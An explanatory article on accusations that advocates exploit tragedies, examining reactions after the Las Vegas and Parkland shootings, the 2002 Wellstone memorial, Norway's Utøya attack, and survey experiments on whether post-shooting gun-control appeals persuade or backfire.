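# Public backlash against advocates accused of exploiting tragedies for their cause

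## What does it mean to exploit a tragedy, and what counts as a backlash?

Campaigners often push hardest for a policy just after a disaster that it might have prevented. Opponents commonly accuse them of exploiting the dead, or of "politicising a tragedy". The most familiar examples come from American arguments about gun control after mass shootings. The accusation can also arise when scientists link a hurricane or a wildfire to climate change, and when AI safety groups (non-profits and campaigns that work to reduce severe risks from AI) argue for regulation after an incident involving an AI system.

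The response to the Las Vegas shooting of October 2017 was typical. On the night of Sunday 1 October, a gunman fired from a high-rise hotel room into the crowd at a country music festival. By that week's count, 59 people died and more than 500 were injured. On Monday morning Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut, a Democrat and the most vocal advocate of gun control in Congress, said it was time for Congress to "get off its ass and do something". According to Roll Call's *Las Vegas Shooting Reignites Gun Debate on Capitol Hill* (2017), Senator Edward Markey, also a Democrat, called for a ban on assault weapons the same day.

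Republicans also replied on Monday. John Cornyn of Texas, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, called politicising the shooting "beyond disgusting", according to Action News Jax. *Senior GOP Senator Weighs Curbs on Altering Semiautomatic Guns* (Dennis, 2017) reported that he expected a "respectful period" before any gun legislation moved. On Tuesday Mitch McConnell, then the Senate majority leader, told reporters that it was "premature" to discuss legislative solutions with the investigation unfinished. Fox News also quoted him calling it "particularly inappropriate to politicize an event like this". On the Senate floor that day, McConnell offered condolences and then turned, "on an entirely different matter", to the budget and tax reform (Congressional Record, 2017). Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, spoke next and asked for gun laws.

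To accuse someone of exploiting a tragedy is to say that they are using it to advance a cause they already held. Whether they are doing so is a question of fact, and usually an easy one. Murphy had campaigned for gun control since the Sandy Hook school shooting of 2012, and CT Mirror (2017) reported that he and his fellow Connecticut senator, Richard Blumenthal, planned to reintroduce bills that had failed in earlier Congresses. The accusation also implies that this is wrong, and critics give different reasons. Cornyn considered it disrespectful to the victims. Kyle Wingfield, a newspaper columnist in Atlanta, objected that advocates offer the same remedies whatever the facts of the case. Kevin Rennie, a former Republican state legislator in Connecticut, objected that Murphy had endorsed a fundraising appeal for gun control groups that also let donors give to his own re-election campaign.

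Some people who rejected the other complaints partly accepted Rennie's. Murphy's spokeswoman conceded the email should have been clearer about where donations could go. Ron Schurin, a political scientist at the University of Connecticut, called the Republican criticism of Democrats "outrageous" but thought a case could be made against politicians fundraising over a tragedy.

The people making the charge were mostly opponents of the policy, and one of the loudest in Connecticut, Matthew Corey, was running for Murphy's seat, so their words are poor evidence of what the public thinks. Research on gay rights also gives reason to be wary of claims of public backlash. In *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes*, Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2015) found no such backlash, even among groups predisposed to dislike gay people, although journalists had long described a fierce one against each legal advance.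 They used experiments and survey data, including a survey in the days after two Supreme Court rulings in 2013. *Elite Mobilization* (2024) suggests that what looks like a public backlash is more consistent with elites organising to block the change.

*More Republican Voters Support Stronger Gun Control Measures* (Easley, 2017) reports that 49% of Republican voters favoured stricter gun control in a Morning Consult poll, five points more than in an earlier survey. This was in October 2017, while Republican senators were accusing Democrats of exploiting the deaths. The poll doesn't settle whether those voters agreed with the accusation, because someone can want stricter laws and still find the timing distasteful.

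### Credibility loss, backfire and no effect

For an advocate, a backlash is a measurable loss that the advocacy itself causes, either credibility loss or backfire. In credibility loss, the audience finds the speaker less trustworthy, competent or sincere after hearing the appeal. In backfire, the audience moves away from the policy or belief that the appeal supports.

People can turn against an advocate without turning against the policy, and vice versa. A voter who reads Murphy's fundraising email may decide that he is an opportunist but favour background checks as much as before. A gun owner may think Murphy is sincere and, for that very reason, oppose his bills more strongly. A study that measures only support for the policy or only trust in the advocate can therefore miss the other kind of backlash.

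For an advocate deciding whether to speak, credibility loss matters because it affects whether people will listen next time, especially if the advocate's influence rests on a reputation for expertise or neutrality. Backfire matters because silence might then serve the cause better. If the appeal doesn't change the audience's views, the critics' warning and the advocate's hope are both wrong, but the effort might still be worth making for reasons other than persuading opponents. Murphy's spokeswoman described his purpose as building a well-funded political movement, and an email that changes no minds can still bring in money and volunteers.

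Researchers disagree about how large a loss must be to count. Bishin and colleagues define backlash as a large, negative and enduring shift in opinion against a policy or group, so a dip in support that fades in a fortnight would not qualify. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, use a much lower bar. Let Y(message) be the attitude that a person would express after seeing a message in favour of some policy, and Y(control) the attitude that the same person would express without it. The effect of the message on that person is

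τ = Y(message) − Y(control)

and the person has "backlashed" if τ is below zero. The same subtraction works for credibility loss if Y stands for trust in the speaker.

Nobody can observe both values for one person, since each person either sees the message or doesn't. Researchers therefore estimate the average of τ, both for everyone and for subgroups such as people who already opposed the policy, among whom theories of backlash predict a negative effect. A clearly negative average shows that the message made at least some people less supportive, but a zero or positive average doesn't rule that out.

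### What survey experiments and polls can show

A survey experiment randomly assigns people to groups, shows each group a different message, and compares their answers. Because assignment is random, the groups should differ on average only in the message they saw, so a gap between their answers larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the message.

Guess and Coppock ran an experiment on gun control from 22 to 28 June 2016, starting about ten days after a gunman attacked the Pulse nightclub in Orlando, Florida. In a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans, one group saw graphs linking gun control to better outcomes on gun homicides, suicides, accidents and assaults, another saw graphs showing the opposite, and a control group saw none. Among people who had opposed stricter laws beforehand, the favourable graphs raised support by about three percentage points, with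 a standard error of four. This effect is not distinguishable from zero, and the data are also consistent with a loss of up to about five points. The only clear change was among supporters of gun control, whose support fell by about eight points when they saw the unfavourable graphs. The graphs came from a fictitious academic article, with no politician speaking and nobody invoking the victims, so the experiment offers some evidence about backfire in a heated week but none about credibility loss.

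The choice of comparison group matters too. *Republican rhetoric on mass shootings does not change public opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment from autumn 2024 in which the political scientist Anil Menon and two co-authors divided 3,000 American adults into five groups. Four groups read about a fictional mass shooting, and three of those also read a Republican politician's response: condolences, blame placed on mental illness and criminals, or support for "red flag" laws, which let courts take guns from people judged dangerous. The fifth group read nothing. This design let the researchers separate the effect of hearing about a shooting from the effect of what a politician said about it. None of the responses changed support for any of six gun policies, or beliefs about what causes gun violence.

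Menon's team acknowledged that reading a short text once is a poor substitute for a week of television and social media. Barabas and Jerit (2010) raised similar concerns when they tested whether survey experiments predict how opinion changes after real political events. They noted that an experimental setting may exaggerate an effect or use messages unlike real ones.

A before-and-after poll asks the same question on two dates, so it can measure how opinion changed around a real event, but it can't isolate which part of the event caused the change. Between the two dates, people learn of a shooting, watch the coverage, and hear both the appeals for new laws and the charge that those appeals are exploitative. If support for gun control then rises by five points, the appeals may have caused the rise, had no effect, or even kept it from being larger.

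A more careful version uses a survey that happens to be under way when the event strikes, and compares people interviewed before it with people interviewed after. *Unexpected Event during Survey Design* (2019) sets out the assumptions this requires, chiefly that the timing of an interview is unrelated to the opinions of the person interviewed. Even if those assumptions hold, the comparison measures the combined effect of the event and everything that followed from it. In *Does “Politicizing” Gun Violence Increase Support for Gun Control?*, Kantack and Paschall (2020) combined this comparison with an experiment, which they ran immediately before and after the Las Vegas shooting. Since a backlash is by definition caused by the advocacy, experiments are better evidence for it, and polls are mainly useful for checking whether a change as large as the experimental effect happened outside the survey.

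### The dispute about waiting

Whether advocates ought to wait is a separate question from whether speaking at once hurts them. The case for waiting rests partly on respect. Joens-Witherow (2017), in *Politics and Respect in the Wake of Mass Shootings*, points out that senators were citing the Las Vegas deaths to support their demands before many of the families had much chance to grieve. But she adds that families may find it just as disrespectful if nobody discusses how to prevent the next shooting. Neither she nor the senators had asked the families, and there is no reason to expect them all to agree.

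The other reason to wait is that the facts emerge slowly. Wingfield (2017), in *How not to 'politicize' a tragedy like Las Vegas*, accepts that politics is how a democracy solves problems and objects only to remedies that don't fit the case. Murphy was promoting universal background checks, but the Las Vegas gunman had reportedly passed at least two in the previous year. The gunmen in Orlando, Aurora and Tucson had also passed them, and the Sandy Hook gunman stole his weapons from his mother. Wingfield wants advocates to gather the facts, work out which policies might have prevented the shooting, test those policies against other shootings, and aim for modest steps.

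This objection is stronger against some proposals than others. Investigators soon reported that the Las Vegas gunman had fitted rifles with "bump stocks", devices that let a semiautomatic rifle fire almost like a machine gun. By Wednesday Senator Dianne Feinstein, a Democrat, had introduced a bill to ban them, a proposal closely tied to the facts of the shooting. John Thune, the third-ranking Senate Republican, had said on Tuesday that Congress might look at such modifications, though he wanted more details first.

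Acting in haste can also do harm. In WhoWhatWhy's *How Politicians Try to Shut Down Debates Following Tragedies*, the political scientist Monika McDermott gave the example of the Patriot Act, the surveillance law that Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. She thought it almost certain that the law would not have gone so far if legislators had let things cool down.

McDermott nonetheless thought it makes political sense to press for change soon after a tragedy, and her reasoning is the core of the case against waiting. Support for gun control tends to jump after a mass shooting and then return to its previous level, she said, and once attention has moved on the opportunity may be gone. Some evidence suggests that opponents are more open to gun control in the days after a shooting. Quartz's *The best time to talk about gun control* describes a University of Kansas survey of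 more than 1,200 Americans six days after the Orlando shooting. Strong conservatives who reported high anxiety were about 40 percentage points more likely to favour gun laws than strong conservatives who reported little. But the survey compared different people at a single moment, so the anxious conservatives may have differed from the calm ones in other ways. The researchers also did not test whether an appeal from a politician would have moved either group.

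Advocates also argue that asking for delay is itself a political move. Murphy's spokeswoman attributed calls for a pause to the gun lobby and to people who want the status quo never to change. Cornyn had a stake in the debate because, as Texas Standard noted, he was an author of one of the bills Democrats wanted withdrawn, which would have let permit holders carry concealed guns across state lines. Requests for delay also seldom came with an end date. A month after Las Vegas, a mass shooting in Texas brought the same calls for patience, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked in a speech, "well, for how long?", according to Journal-News. TIME's *Republicans Are Already Rejecting New Gun Control Laws After Las Vegas* recounts that Feinstein told reporters after that shooting that she had expected Columbine and Sandy Hook to change things.

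Still, the pause in October 2017 helped both sides. Paul Ryan, the Republican Speaker of the House, dropped plans to bring up a bill that week that would have made silencers easier to buy. Schumer reminded the Senate that Republicans had already postponed a hearing on the bill after a gunman attacked the congressional baseball team.

Politicians of both parties abandon the principle of waiting to debate policy after an attack when the attack suits their agenda. In October 2017, Donald Trump's White House said it was too soon to discuss policy, but CBS News' *Reality Check*, a segment by the Minneapolis station WCCO, collected examples of Trump making political points soon after earlier attacks. As a candidate, he accepted congratulations for "being right on Islamic terrorism" on the day of the Orlando shooting. He criticised President Obama on Twitter just after the Paris attacks of November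 2015, and two days after the San Bernardino shooting that December he told a rally that armed victims would have survived. His press secretary, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, said there was a time and place for political debate while also arguing that strict gun laws had not worked in Chicago.

All of WCCO's examples come from one man, but WhoWhatWhy found the same habit in others. On 31 October 2017, a month after the Las Vegas shooting, a man killed people with a truck in New York. He had entered the country through a visa lottery that Schumer had helped create. Peter King, a Republican congressman who had called it inappropriate to raise gun control so soon after the shooting, agreed that immigrants needed tighter vetting. Schumer, who had asked for gun laws two days after Las Vegas, accused Trump of "politicizing" the truck attack by calling for immigration reform.

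David Barker, a political scientist at American University, told WhoWhatWhy that both sides make the charge but that Republicans have traditionally made it more, because they are less inclined to answer social problems with new federal policy. The kind of event also matters. After a mass shooting, Democrats are usually the ones with a law to propose. Pew Research Center's *Democrats more likely to mention guns in Facebook posts* (2017) found that Democrats in Congress were far more likely than Republicans to mention guns when posting about the Las Vegas shooting. Barker added that politicians make the charge "because it works", by stifling discussion of policies that people might support. He may be right, but this was his judgement, and he cited no measurement.

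Cornyn's own responses to shootings have varied. In May 2022, two days after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, he was leading the Republican side of talks on gun legislation while his fellow Texan Ted Cruz was blaming Democrats and the media for politicising the deaths (The Texas Tribune, *Tale of two senators*, 2022). In September 2025, less than a week after a shooting at an immigration enforcement facility in Dallas, Cornyn condemned the attack on the Senate floor and, in the same speech, warned Democrats that their "path of violence and division" would cost them the midterm elections (Senator Cornyn's office, *Cornyn on Shooting at Dallas ICE Facility, Schumer Shutdown*, 2025).

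## How many people think advocates exploit tragedies, and when has it cost them support?

Testing David Barker's claim that politicians make the exploitation charge "because it works" requires evidence from the public. Some of the most direct evidence comes from Norway, where most of those killed in the terrorist attack of July 2011 belonged to the Labour Party's youth wing. Nearly ten years later, researchers asked a representative sample of Norwegians whether Labour had exploited the attack, and about three in ten agreed that it had.

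That doesn't show that Labour lost support because of it. The best-known example of a loss is from the US, where a senator's memorial service turned into a campaign rally a week before the 2002 election. The Democrats probably lost votes over it, though fewer than is usually claimed. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, survivors began campaigning for new gun laws almost immediately, and support for those laws rose.

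### The Wellstone memorial

Paul Wellstone, a Democratic senator from Minnesota, died in a plane crash on 25 October 2002 while seeking a third term, eleven days before the election. The crash also killed his wife, his daughter and three of his staff. Former vice president Walter Mondale replaced him on the ballot against the Republican Norm Coleman. On 29 October, about 20,000 people filled a college basketball arena for a three-hour memorial service. Several thousand more watched on big screens outside in the cold, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Mondale's entry energizes Minnesota race*.

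Rick Kahn, a friend of Wellstone's who had worked on his campaign, used his speech to urge Republicans to support Mondale. MPR News' *Revisiting the Wellstone memorial service* describes the speech by Tom Harkin, a Democratic senator from Iowa, as the more rousing of the two. The crowd booed Trent Lott, the Senate Republican leader. According to TIME, Senator John Kerry, a Democrat with presidential ambitions, called Lott the next morning to say how bad he felt.

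WORLD's *Coleman surging in Minnesota* cited Republican sources who said their internal polls had Mondale three points ahead on the weekend after the crash and seven ahead by the day of the service. A Star Tribune poll, which MPR reported on 30 October, had him eight points ahead. Before the final weekend of the campaign, WORLD reported a new poll with Coleman ahead by 43% to 42%. "Everything changed Tuesday night", a Republican operative told the magazine. Coleman won on 5 November by 49.5% to 47.3%, a margin of 49,451 votes, according to the University of Minnesota's *U.S. Senate, 2002 Election*. Another 11,381 people voted for Wellstone, less than a quarter of Coleman's margin.

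The margin therefore moved by about ten points in a week, which would require only five in every hundred voters to switch from Mondale to Coleman. The memorial could explain the timing, but there are other explanations for the shift.

Mondale's lead was new and may have rested on grief. Wellstone and Coleman had started the race neck and neck, according to The Minnesota Daily's *Tumultuous Senate race nears vote*, so the final result was close to where the contest had stood before Wellstone died. A sympathy vote also had a recent precedent. In 2000 Mel Carnahan, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Missouri, died in a plane crash shortly before the election and still beat John Ashcroft; his widow took the seat. Two political scientists from the University of Missouri, Lana Stein and David Kimball, had expected sympathy to help Wellstone's successor in the same way, according to The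 Minnesota Daily's *Political effect of Wellstone's death still widely contested*. That sympathy might have faded within the week whatever happened at the service.

Coleman also went back to campaigning in earnest. Ashcroft had suspended his campaign for ten days after Carnahan's death, and The Christian Science Monitor reported that Republicans were determined not to repeat the experience. The day after the memorial, Coleman began a flying tour of the state, and Minnesota's Democrats formally chose Mondale as their candidate. A poll taken at the end of that week would reflect the combined effect of all these events.

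*The Sympathy Vote* (2003), a paper for the American Political Science Association's annual meeting, examines how Mondale's advantage disappeared. It argues that the memorial was part of the reason, but that a fuller explanation must include the psychology of sympathy and the news coverage of that final week. This seems right. The memorial may have hurt Mondale by ending voters' sympathy early, in which case it would have lost him some support, but less than the full ten-point swing.

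#### Mark Penn's poll

In a private national poll reported by TIME, Mark Penn, Bill Clinton's former pollster, found that 68% of voters knew about the service. Forty-nine percent of voters said it made them less likely to vote for a Democrat, as did 67% of independents.

These numbers almost certainly overstate the loss. TIME's item gives no question wording or sample size, and it doesn't make clear whether the 49% refers to all voters or only to those who had heard of the service. If the 67% covered all independents, and independents knew about the service at the national rate, then practically every independent who had heard of it was put off, which is hard to believe. If the percentages instead refer to people who had heard of it, the 49% amounts to about a third of the electorate.

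The third who said the service made them less likely to vote Democratic do not represent that many lost votes, because many of them would never have voted Democratic anyway. The question also asks people to judge how the service affected them, and most will answer by reporting whether they disapproved of it. The figure for independents is more useful because they had less reason to answer out of party loyalty, but it still measures disapproval.

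Penn didn't think the memorial decided the election. His poll also found that 65% of voters thought Democrats weren't supportive enough of President Bush's war on terror. "That was the issue," he told TIME. "But the memorial didn't help." As a Democratic pollster, he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the damage, but other researchers could not check a private poll.

#### Who paid for it

*Wellstone aide Rick Kahn reflects on his controversial speech at memorial service* (Zdechlik, 2003) reported seven months after the memorial that Democratic leaders in Minnesota thought the backlash had lost Mondale the election. Kahn found it hard to understand why anyone would vote against other candidates because of something he had said. But Mondale does seem to have lost votes over the speeches Kahn and Harkin gave, which suggests that advocates' words can reduce support for others on their side.

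The service also affected who served out the rest of Wellstone's term. Jesse Ventura, Minnesota's independent governor, said afterwards that he had meant to appoint a Democrat, according to MPR News. After the service he appointed Dean Barkley, who was not a Democrat.

Six years after the memorial, MPR News reported that people were still vilifying Kahn. It described him as a man few had heard of before that night, who by all accounts had been overcome with grief. In 2017, it published a photograph with the headline *In 2002, Rick Kahn turned Wellstone memorial into political rally*.

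### Norway and the "Utøya card"

On 22 July 2011 Anders Behring Breivik, a far-right extremist, set off a bomb outside the prime minister's office in Oslo, killing eight people. He then went to the island of Utøya, where the Labour Party's youth wing, the AUF, was holding its summer camp, and killed 69 people, 33 of them under 18. Labour led the government at the time, and Breivik hated it for its part in making Norway multicultural. Until 2007 he had been a member of the Progress Party, a right-wing populist party that wants stricter immigration rules.

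Jens Stoltenberg, Norway's prime minister and Labour's leader, chose not to draw an immediate political lesson from the killings. He called them an attack on democracy rather than on his party, and 82% of Norwegians approved of his response. His speechwriter later wrote that he had felt it impossible to call the massacre "political" without seeming self-pitying.

Others in the party thought this left the killer's ideas unexamined. Eskil Pedersen, who led the AUF, complained in March 2013 that political parties and the media had met its attempts to discuss extremism "with silence". Anna Grøndahl Larsen, a media researcher, studied Norwegian news coverage from 2013 to 2019 and found that Labour politicians, some of them survivors, repeatedly made the same complaint, and that other parties seldom argued with them or took up the subject (in *The Long-Term Impacts of the July 22, 2011 Attacks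 in Norway*, edited by Bjørgo and Jupskås, 2021). She thought one reason was that the complaint concerned parties Norwegians regarded as legitimate, above all the Progress Party.

Regjeringen.no's *22. juli i det politiske ordskiftet* (2020), a Norwegian government text, describes the exploitation charge in Norway as the claim that Labour members hold a "22 July card", which they can play to win sympathy and escape criticism. In 2018, just after parliament voted down a proposal to let the state take citizenship from terrorism suspects without going to court, Sylvi Listhaug, the Progress Party's justice minister, attacked Labour on Facebook over the rights of terrorists. The government text calls her post the turning point in how openly politicians argued about the 22 July attack. The European Wergeland Centre's *Senere kulturelle uttrykk og offentlige samtaler* (2020) notes that the post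 provoked many in Labour, particularly those who had lived through the attack.

#### How many Norwegians agreed

In December 2020 C-REX, the University of Oslo's centre for research on extremism, commissioned a survey of a representative web panel. Just over 2,000 people took part, 44% of those invited. One of many questions asked them to rate the statement "The Labor Party has exploited July 22 for political gain" on a seven-point scale from complete disagreement to complete agreement.

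In the research article by Anders Ravik Jupskås and Øyvind Solheim, 30% agreed with the charge to a greater or lesser extent, while 56% disagreed (31% completely, 15% somewhat and 10% a little). The remaining 14% or so took no side. Press coverage gave different figures for the share who agreed. Science Norway's *New study shows Norwegians disagree about who was impacted by the terror* put it at a quarter, and VG's *How do Norwegians interpret July 22 today*, a summary written by the researchers, put it at a third.

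Jupskås told Science Norway that this was perhaps what had surprised the researchers most. The wording may have raised agreement a little, because some people with no firm view tend to agree with statements of this kind. The statement also covered nearly ten years of a whole party's conduct, so respondents could have been thinking of a speech, a campaign or a single remark.

People who accepted the charge also tended to think that the attack had made it harder to speak freely and that Norway's immigration policy had caused the attack. The researchers combined the three opinions into a "far-right narrative", which 8% of respondents fully supported and 19% partly supported. Support was strongest among people with extreme-right views, and also higher among opponents of immigration, people with little trust in government and parliament, and voters for the Progress Party and smaller parties further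 right. Compared with Centre Party voters, Conservative voters were somewhat more likely to support the narrative and Labour voters were less likely.

Most of the 30% who accepted the charge showed no support for right-wing extremism on the researchers' measure. Only 2% of the sample scored high on it, and another 9% showed some support. Even if all of them had accepted the charge, they would make up little more than a third of those who did. Opposition to immigration was far more common, with 58% of the sample at least partly opposed. The researchers note that people with more moderate views, including supporters of the mainstream right, shared parts of the narrative. Prominent Conservatives as well as Progress politicians had accused Labour of playing the card.

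#### Did Labour pay for it?

The survey can't show that Labour lost support by talking about the attack, because it questioned people only once and someone who already disliked Labour would find the accusation easier to believe. The pattern of party loyalties suggests that the accusation mostly gave Labour's existing opponents another reason to dislike the party. Jupskås and Solheim conclude in *Consensus or Conflict?* that the disagreements about 22 July mirror other divisions in Norwegian politics.

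Three in five respondents also agreed with Labour's complaint that Norway had not confronted right-wing extremism enough, twice as many as said that Labour had exploited the attack. But three in five also said that the public debate had dealt with 22 July sufficiently, so the public did not fully side with the AUF.

At the tenth anniversary in July 2021, the AUF argued its case more forcefully than before. *Ten years on, Utoya massacre survivors seek to confront demons* (Deshayes, 2021) reported that polls gave Labour a good chance of returning to power that September. Labour did lead the next government. *Memorials prod a new consensus* (NewsinEnglish.no, 2021) reported that Erna Solberg, the Conservative prime minister, joined other leaders at the ceremonies in acknowledging that the terrorist had targeted Labour, the AUF and their ideas.

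C-REX's *Changeable and finite Utøya* reports a later survey in which 61% of respondents named Labour and its youth wing, the AUF, as the target, and 55% named democracy. In December 2020, 54% had named Labour and the AUF, and 60% democracy. Respondents could choose more than one target. The change followed months of argument across the political spectrum, so it can't all be attributed to the AUF. But if the AUF's campaign had backfired badly, opinion about the target should have moved the other way.

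#### What the charge did to survivors

The backlash seems to have hurt the survivors more than the party. Deshayes reported that when survivors tried to debate the populist right's ideas and its language about immigrants, critics accused them of exploiting the tragedy and told them to leave freedom of expression alone. Snorre Valen, a journalist and former left-wing member of parliament who wrote a book called *The Utøya Card*, argued that the attack had ended up silencing the AUF itself.

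About eight and a half years after the Utøya attack, researchers interviewed 289 survivors, more than half of the roughly 500 people who left the island alive. Ninety-nine of them, or 34%, had received hate speech or threats since the attack, and most of those thought it was because they were survivors. Some senders wished they had died on the island. Others threatened to kill them, praised the terrorist, made severe accusations about the attack or repeated conspiracy theories. Survivors described fear and anger. Some said the abuse had toughened them, and some had withdrawn from social life or politics.

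The 34% includes survivors who received abuse of any kind, not only those accused of exploiting the tragedy. The researchers couldn't say how much of the abuse was a response to political campaigning. The finding still matters for any group whose advocates are themselves victims, because an advocate who stops speaking because of abuse is a loss to the cause that a poll of public attitudes to the party wouldn't detect.

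### The Parkland students

On 14 February 2018 a gunman killed 17 students and staff at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida. Surviving students led a surge of activism for stricter gun laws that began while the funerals were still going on. If speaking soon after a tragedy generally drove people away, this activism should have lost support.

HuffPost and the polling company YouGov interviewed 1,000 American adults on 26–28 February, two weeks after the shooting. Their article, republished by Yerepouni News, reported that opinion had kept moving towards new laws instead of slipping back as it usually does. Support for stricter laws was 58%, compared with between 48% and 54% in the previous year, and 51% said Congress should act to reduce mass shootings, up ten points from the previous year. Half of respondents thought it politically possible to pass stricter laws, up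 from 38% less than two weeks earlier.

The most telling change was among Donald Trump's voters, the people most likely to see the students as opponents. Immediately after the shooting, 43% of them said Congress could tighten gun laws without violating the constitutional right to bear arms, up from 33% after the Las Vegas shooting the previous October. By the end of the month, 52% said so. A separate CBS poll also found that most of the rise in support for stricter laws since December had come from Republicans and independents.

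These results are evidence against a large backfire in the first two weeks, but much weaker evidence about whether the students lost credibility, because the questions were about gun laws and Congress. HuffPost's comparison with the Las Vegas shooting, which killed more people but moved opinion less, hints that the students' campaign made a difference. However, the difference may also reflect the setting, since the Las Vegas shooting was at a concert rather than a school. YouGov drew its sample from a panel of volunteers, and HuffPost doubted whether the momentum would last until the November elections.

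### Why the cases came out differently

The speakers' demands probably mattered most. Kahn wanted votes for a named candidate in an election a week away, so it was clear who would benefit. The Parkland students were asking for laws, which a Republican could support without voting for a Democrat. The AUF's position was more awkward. It wanted the country to confront the ideas behind the attack, but the party closest to some of those ideas competed directly with Labour and was in government from 2013.

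That gave the Norwegian accusation some basis, even if the AUF was entirely sincere. Ove Vanebo, who led the Progress Party's youth wing at the time of the attack, told Science Norway that a reckoning limited to right-wing extremism would be almost banal, since everyone found Breivik's attitudes reprehensible. He had the impression that some people wanted a much broader argument about how multicultural Norway should be. Tonje Brenna, a Labour politician who survived the Utøya attack, said at the same event that she didn't hold any politician responsible for the extreme right and didn't need anyone to distance themselves from the killer. She wanted people to be able to discuss why he had chosen those victims.

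Having suffered personally protected advocates less than one might expect. Kahn was grieving for a friend, and that did not shield him from backlash. The Utøya survivors had as strong a claim to speak as anyone could, but the "card" metaphor turned that claim into an accusation, which grew stronger the more they had suffered. The C-REX statement named the party and not the survivors, so some of the 30% may have sympathized with the young people and distrusted only the politicians around them. The Parkland students, at least at first, had no party whose motives people could attribute to them.

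The setting worsened the backlash in the Wellstone case. People of both parties had come to mourn, and the booing of a guest gave critics a scene that was easy to describe. The only live national broadcast was on C-SPAN, a cable channel that carries political proceedings, but two-thirds of voters in Penn's poll knew about the service. Most of them must have learned of it from later coverage, which by then included the complaint about the rally. An appeal in a newspaper or a committee room offers less to show on television.

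The damage in Minnesota came within days, and the label stayed with Kahn for at least fifteen years. In Norway, Labour held back at first and enjoyed wide approval, but the accusation grew over the years as its members began to speak more plainly. Pedersen made his complaint twenty months after the attack, Listhaug's post came nearly seven years after it, and three in ten Norwegians still agreed with the accusation in 2020. Waiting longer would not have helped the AUF, because its critics objected to the argument whenever it was made.

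## Do appeals for gun control after a mass shooting persuade, fail or backfire?

In experiments, appeals for gun control that mention mass shootings have changed few people's minds in either direction. Researchers can show an appeal to some people and withhold it from others, a comparison that was impossible for the memorial service in the last week of Minnesota's 2002 Senate race.

That should reassure advocates who worry about backfire. It is much weaker evidence on whether they lose credibility, because the researchers asked people about gun laws and seldom about the person calling for them.

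### The Las Vegas experiment

Kantack and Paschall ran the closest test, a survey experiment, immediately before and after the Las Vegas shooting of October 2017. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. They tested arguments for and against gun control, and measured support for expanding background checks on gun buyers and confidence that the checks would work.

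Arguments for gun control changed neither, whether people read them before or after the shooting. Arguments against gun control reduced support for background checks less after the shooting than before it.

Appeals for gun control were equally ineffective before and after the shooting. If the timing had made them look opportunistic enough to put people off, they should have done worse afterward. The shooting weakened only the opponents' arguments, which gives advocates some reason to speak soon even if their own arguments persuade nobody. But the gain is small, since support for gun control did not rise after the shooting among Democrats, Republicans or independents. Kantack and Paschall concluded that even an attack on this scale had not moved opinion enough to affect federal policy.

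The experiment covered one shooting, and its participants differed measurably from the American population. It also measured opinion of the policy, not of anyone promoting it.

### Asking for "common sense" reform or for a specific law

*How the Gun Control Debate Stalls Policy Progress* (Kantack and Paschall, 2017) reports a test, run in the spring before the Las Vegas shooting, of a possible reason why appeals after shootings fail. When advocates respond to a shooting by proposing a specific bill, opponents can ask whether the bill would have prevented that shooting, and often it would not have. The National Rifle Association, the largest American gun-rights group, argued in 2013 that no background check would have prevented the shootings in Newtown, Aurora or Tucson. Senator Marco Rubio used the same argument to explain his votes against new gun laws, and Kyle Wingfield made a more sympathetic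 version of it in a column after the Las Vegas shooting.

Kantack and Paschall thought this reply shifts the debate from whether a policy is good to whether it fits one case, and that advocates usually lose when the debate is about one case. They predicted that a general appeal to safety would persuade more people than a specific proposal. If so, the days after a shooting, when the debate is most specific, might be among the worst times to push for a law.

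To test this, they paid 660 people on Mechanical Turk five cents each. Each participant read one of two arguments for gun control or none, then one of two arguments against it or none, which made nine combinations. Both arguments for gun control began with a call for measures to reduce "mass shootings like Orlando and San Bernardino". One continued with a call for "common sense gun reform" and the other with a call for expanded background checks. One opposing argument was based on the Second Amendment right to bear arms, and the other was that new laws would do nothing because determined attackers would still get guns.

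Participants then rated their support for expanded background checks on a seven-point scale. The table shows each argument's estimated effect in points on that scale, compared with reading no argument from that side. Standard errors are in brackets, and an effect generally has to be about twice its standard error to be distinguishable from chance.

| Argument | Everyone (659) | Liberals (313) | Moderates (122) | Conservatives (224) |
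|---|---|---|---|---|
| For: "common sense" reform | +0.21 (0.17) | +0.17 (0.18) | −0.49 (0.38) | +0.72 (0.34) |
| For: expanded background checks | +0.11 (0.17) | +0.11 (0.18) | −0.30 (0.38) | +0.15 (0.35) |
| Against: Second Amendment | +0.20 (0.17) | +0.50 (0.18) | +0.19 (0.38) | −0.25 (0.34) |
| Against: new laws would do nothing | −0.09 (0.17) | +0.05 (0.18) | −0.07 (0.38) | −0.42 (0.35) |

Neither appeal for gun control had a detectable effect on participants as a whole. The margins of error rule out a fall of more than about a quarter of a point, so a large backfire is unlikely. Conservatives, the group in which one would most expect a backfire, became more supportive after reading the "common sense" appeal. The only backfire on support was among liberals, who became more supportive of background checks after reading the Second Amendment argument.

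On the second question, how well background checks would reduce mass shootings, liberals who read the "common sense" appeal rated the checks about a third of a point less effective on a five-point scale. This is a backfire in the strict sense, because an argument for gun control reduced confidence in a gun control measure among people who favoured it. The reminder of Orlando and San Bernardino may have made shootings seem harder to prevent, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

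These subgroup findings need caution. With four arguments, three ideological groups and two questions, there were 24 estimates. About one should cross the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance, and four did. The gap between conservatives' reactions to the two appeals could also be due to chance. The prediction that general appeals do better therefore got only partial support. The later Las Vegas result counts against the broader claim about timing, because if a shooting gave opponents better arguments, those arguments should have worked better afterwards.

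Both appeals for gun control mentioned the Orlando and San Bernardino shootings, so the experiment also can't show whether the same proposal would have done better or worse if it hadn't mentioned them.

### When a Republican asks for a gun law

Dolan describes an experiment by Anil Menon, Isabel Perera and Colleen Barry in which participants read about a politician. According to UC Merced's *Political Science Professor Anil Menon Featured in JHPPL* (2026), the experiment tested whether Republicans could soften the divide over gun rights by giving up "thoughts and prayers", the phrase they had commonly used to offer condolences, which had become unpopular as shootings grew more frequent.

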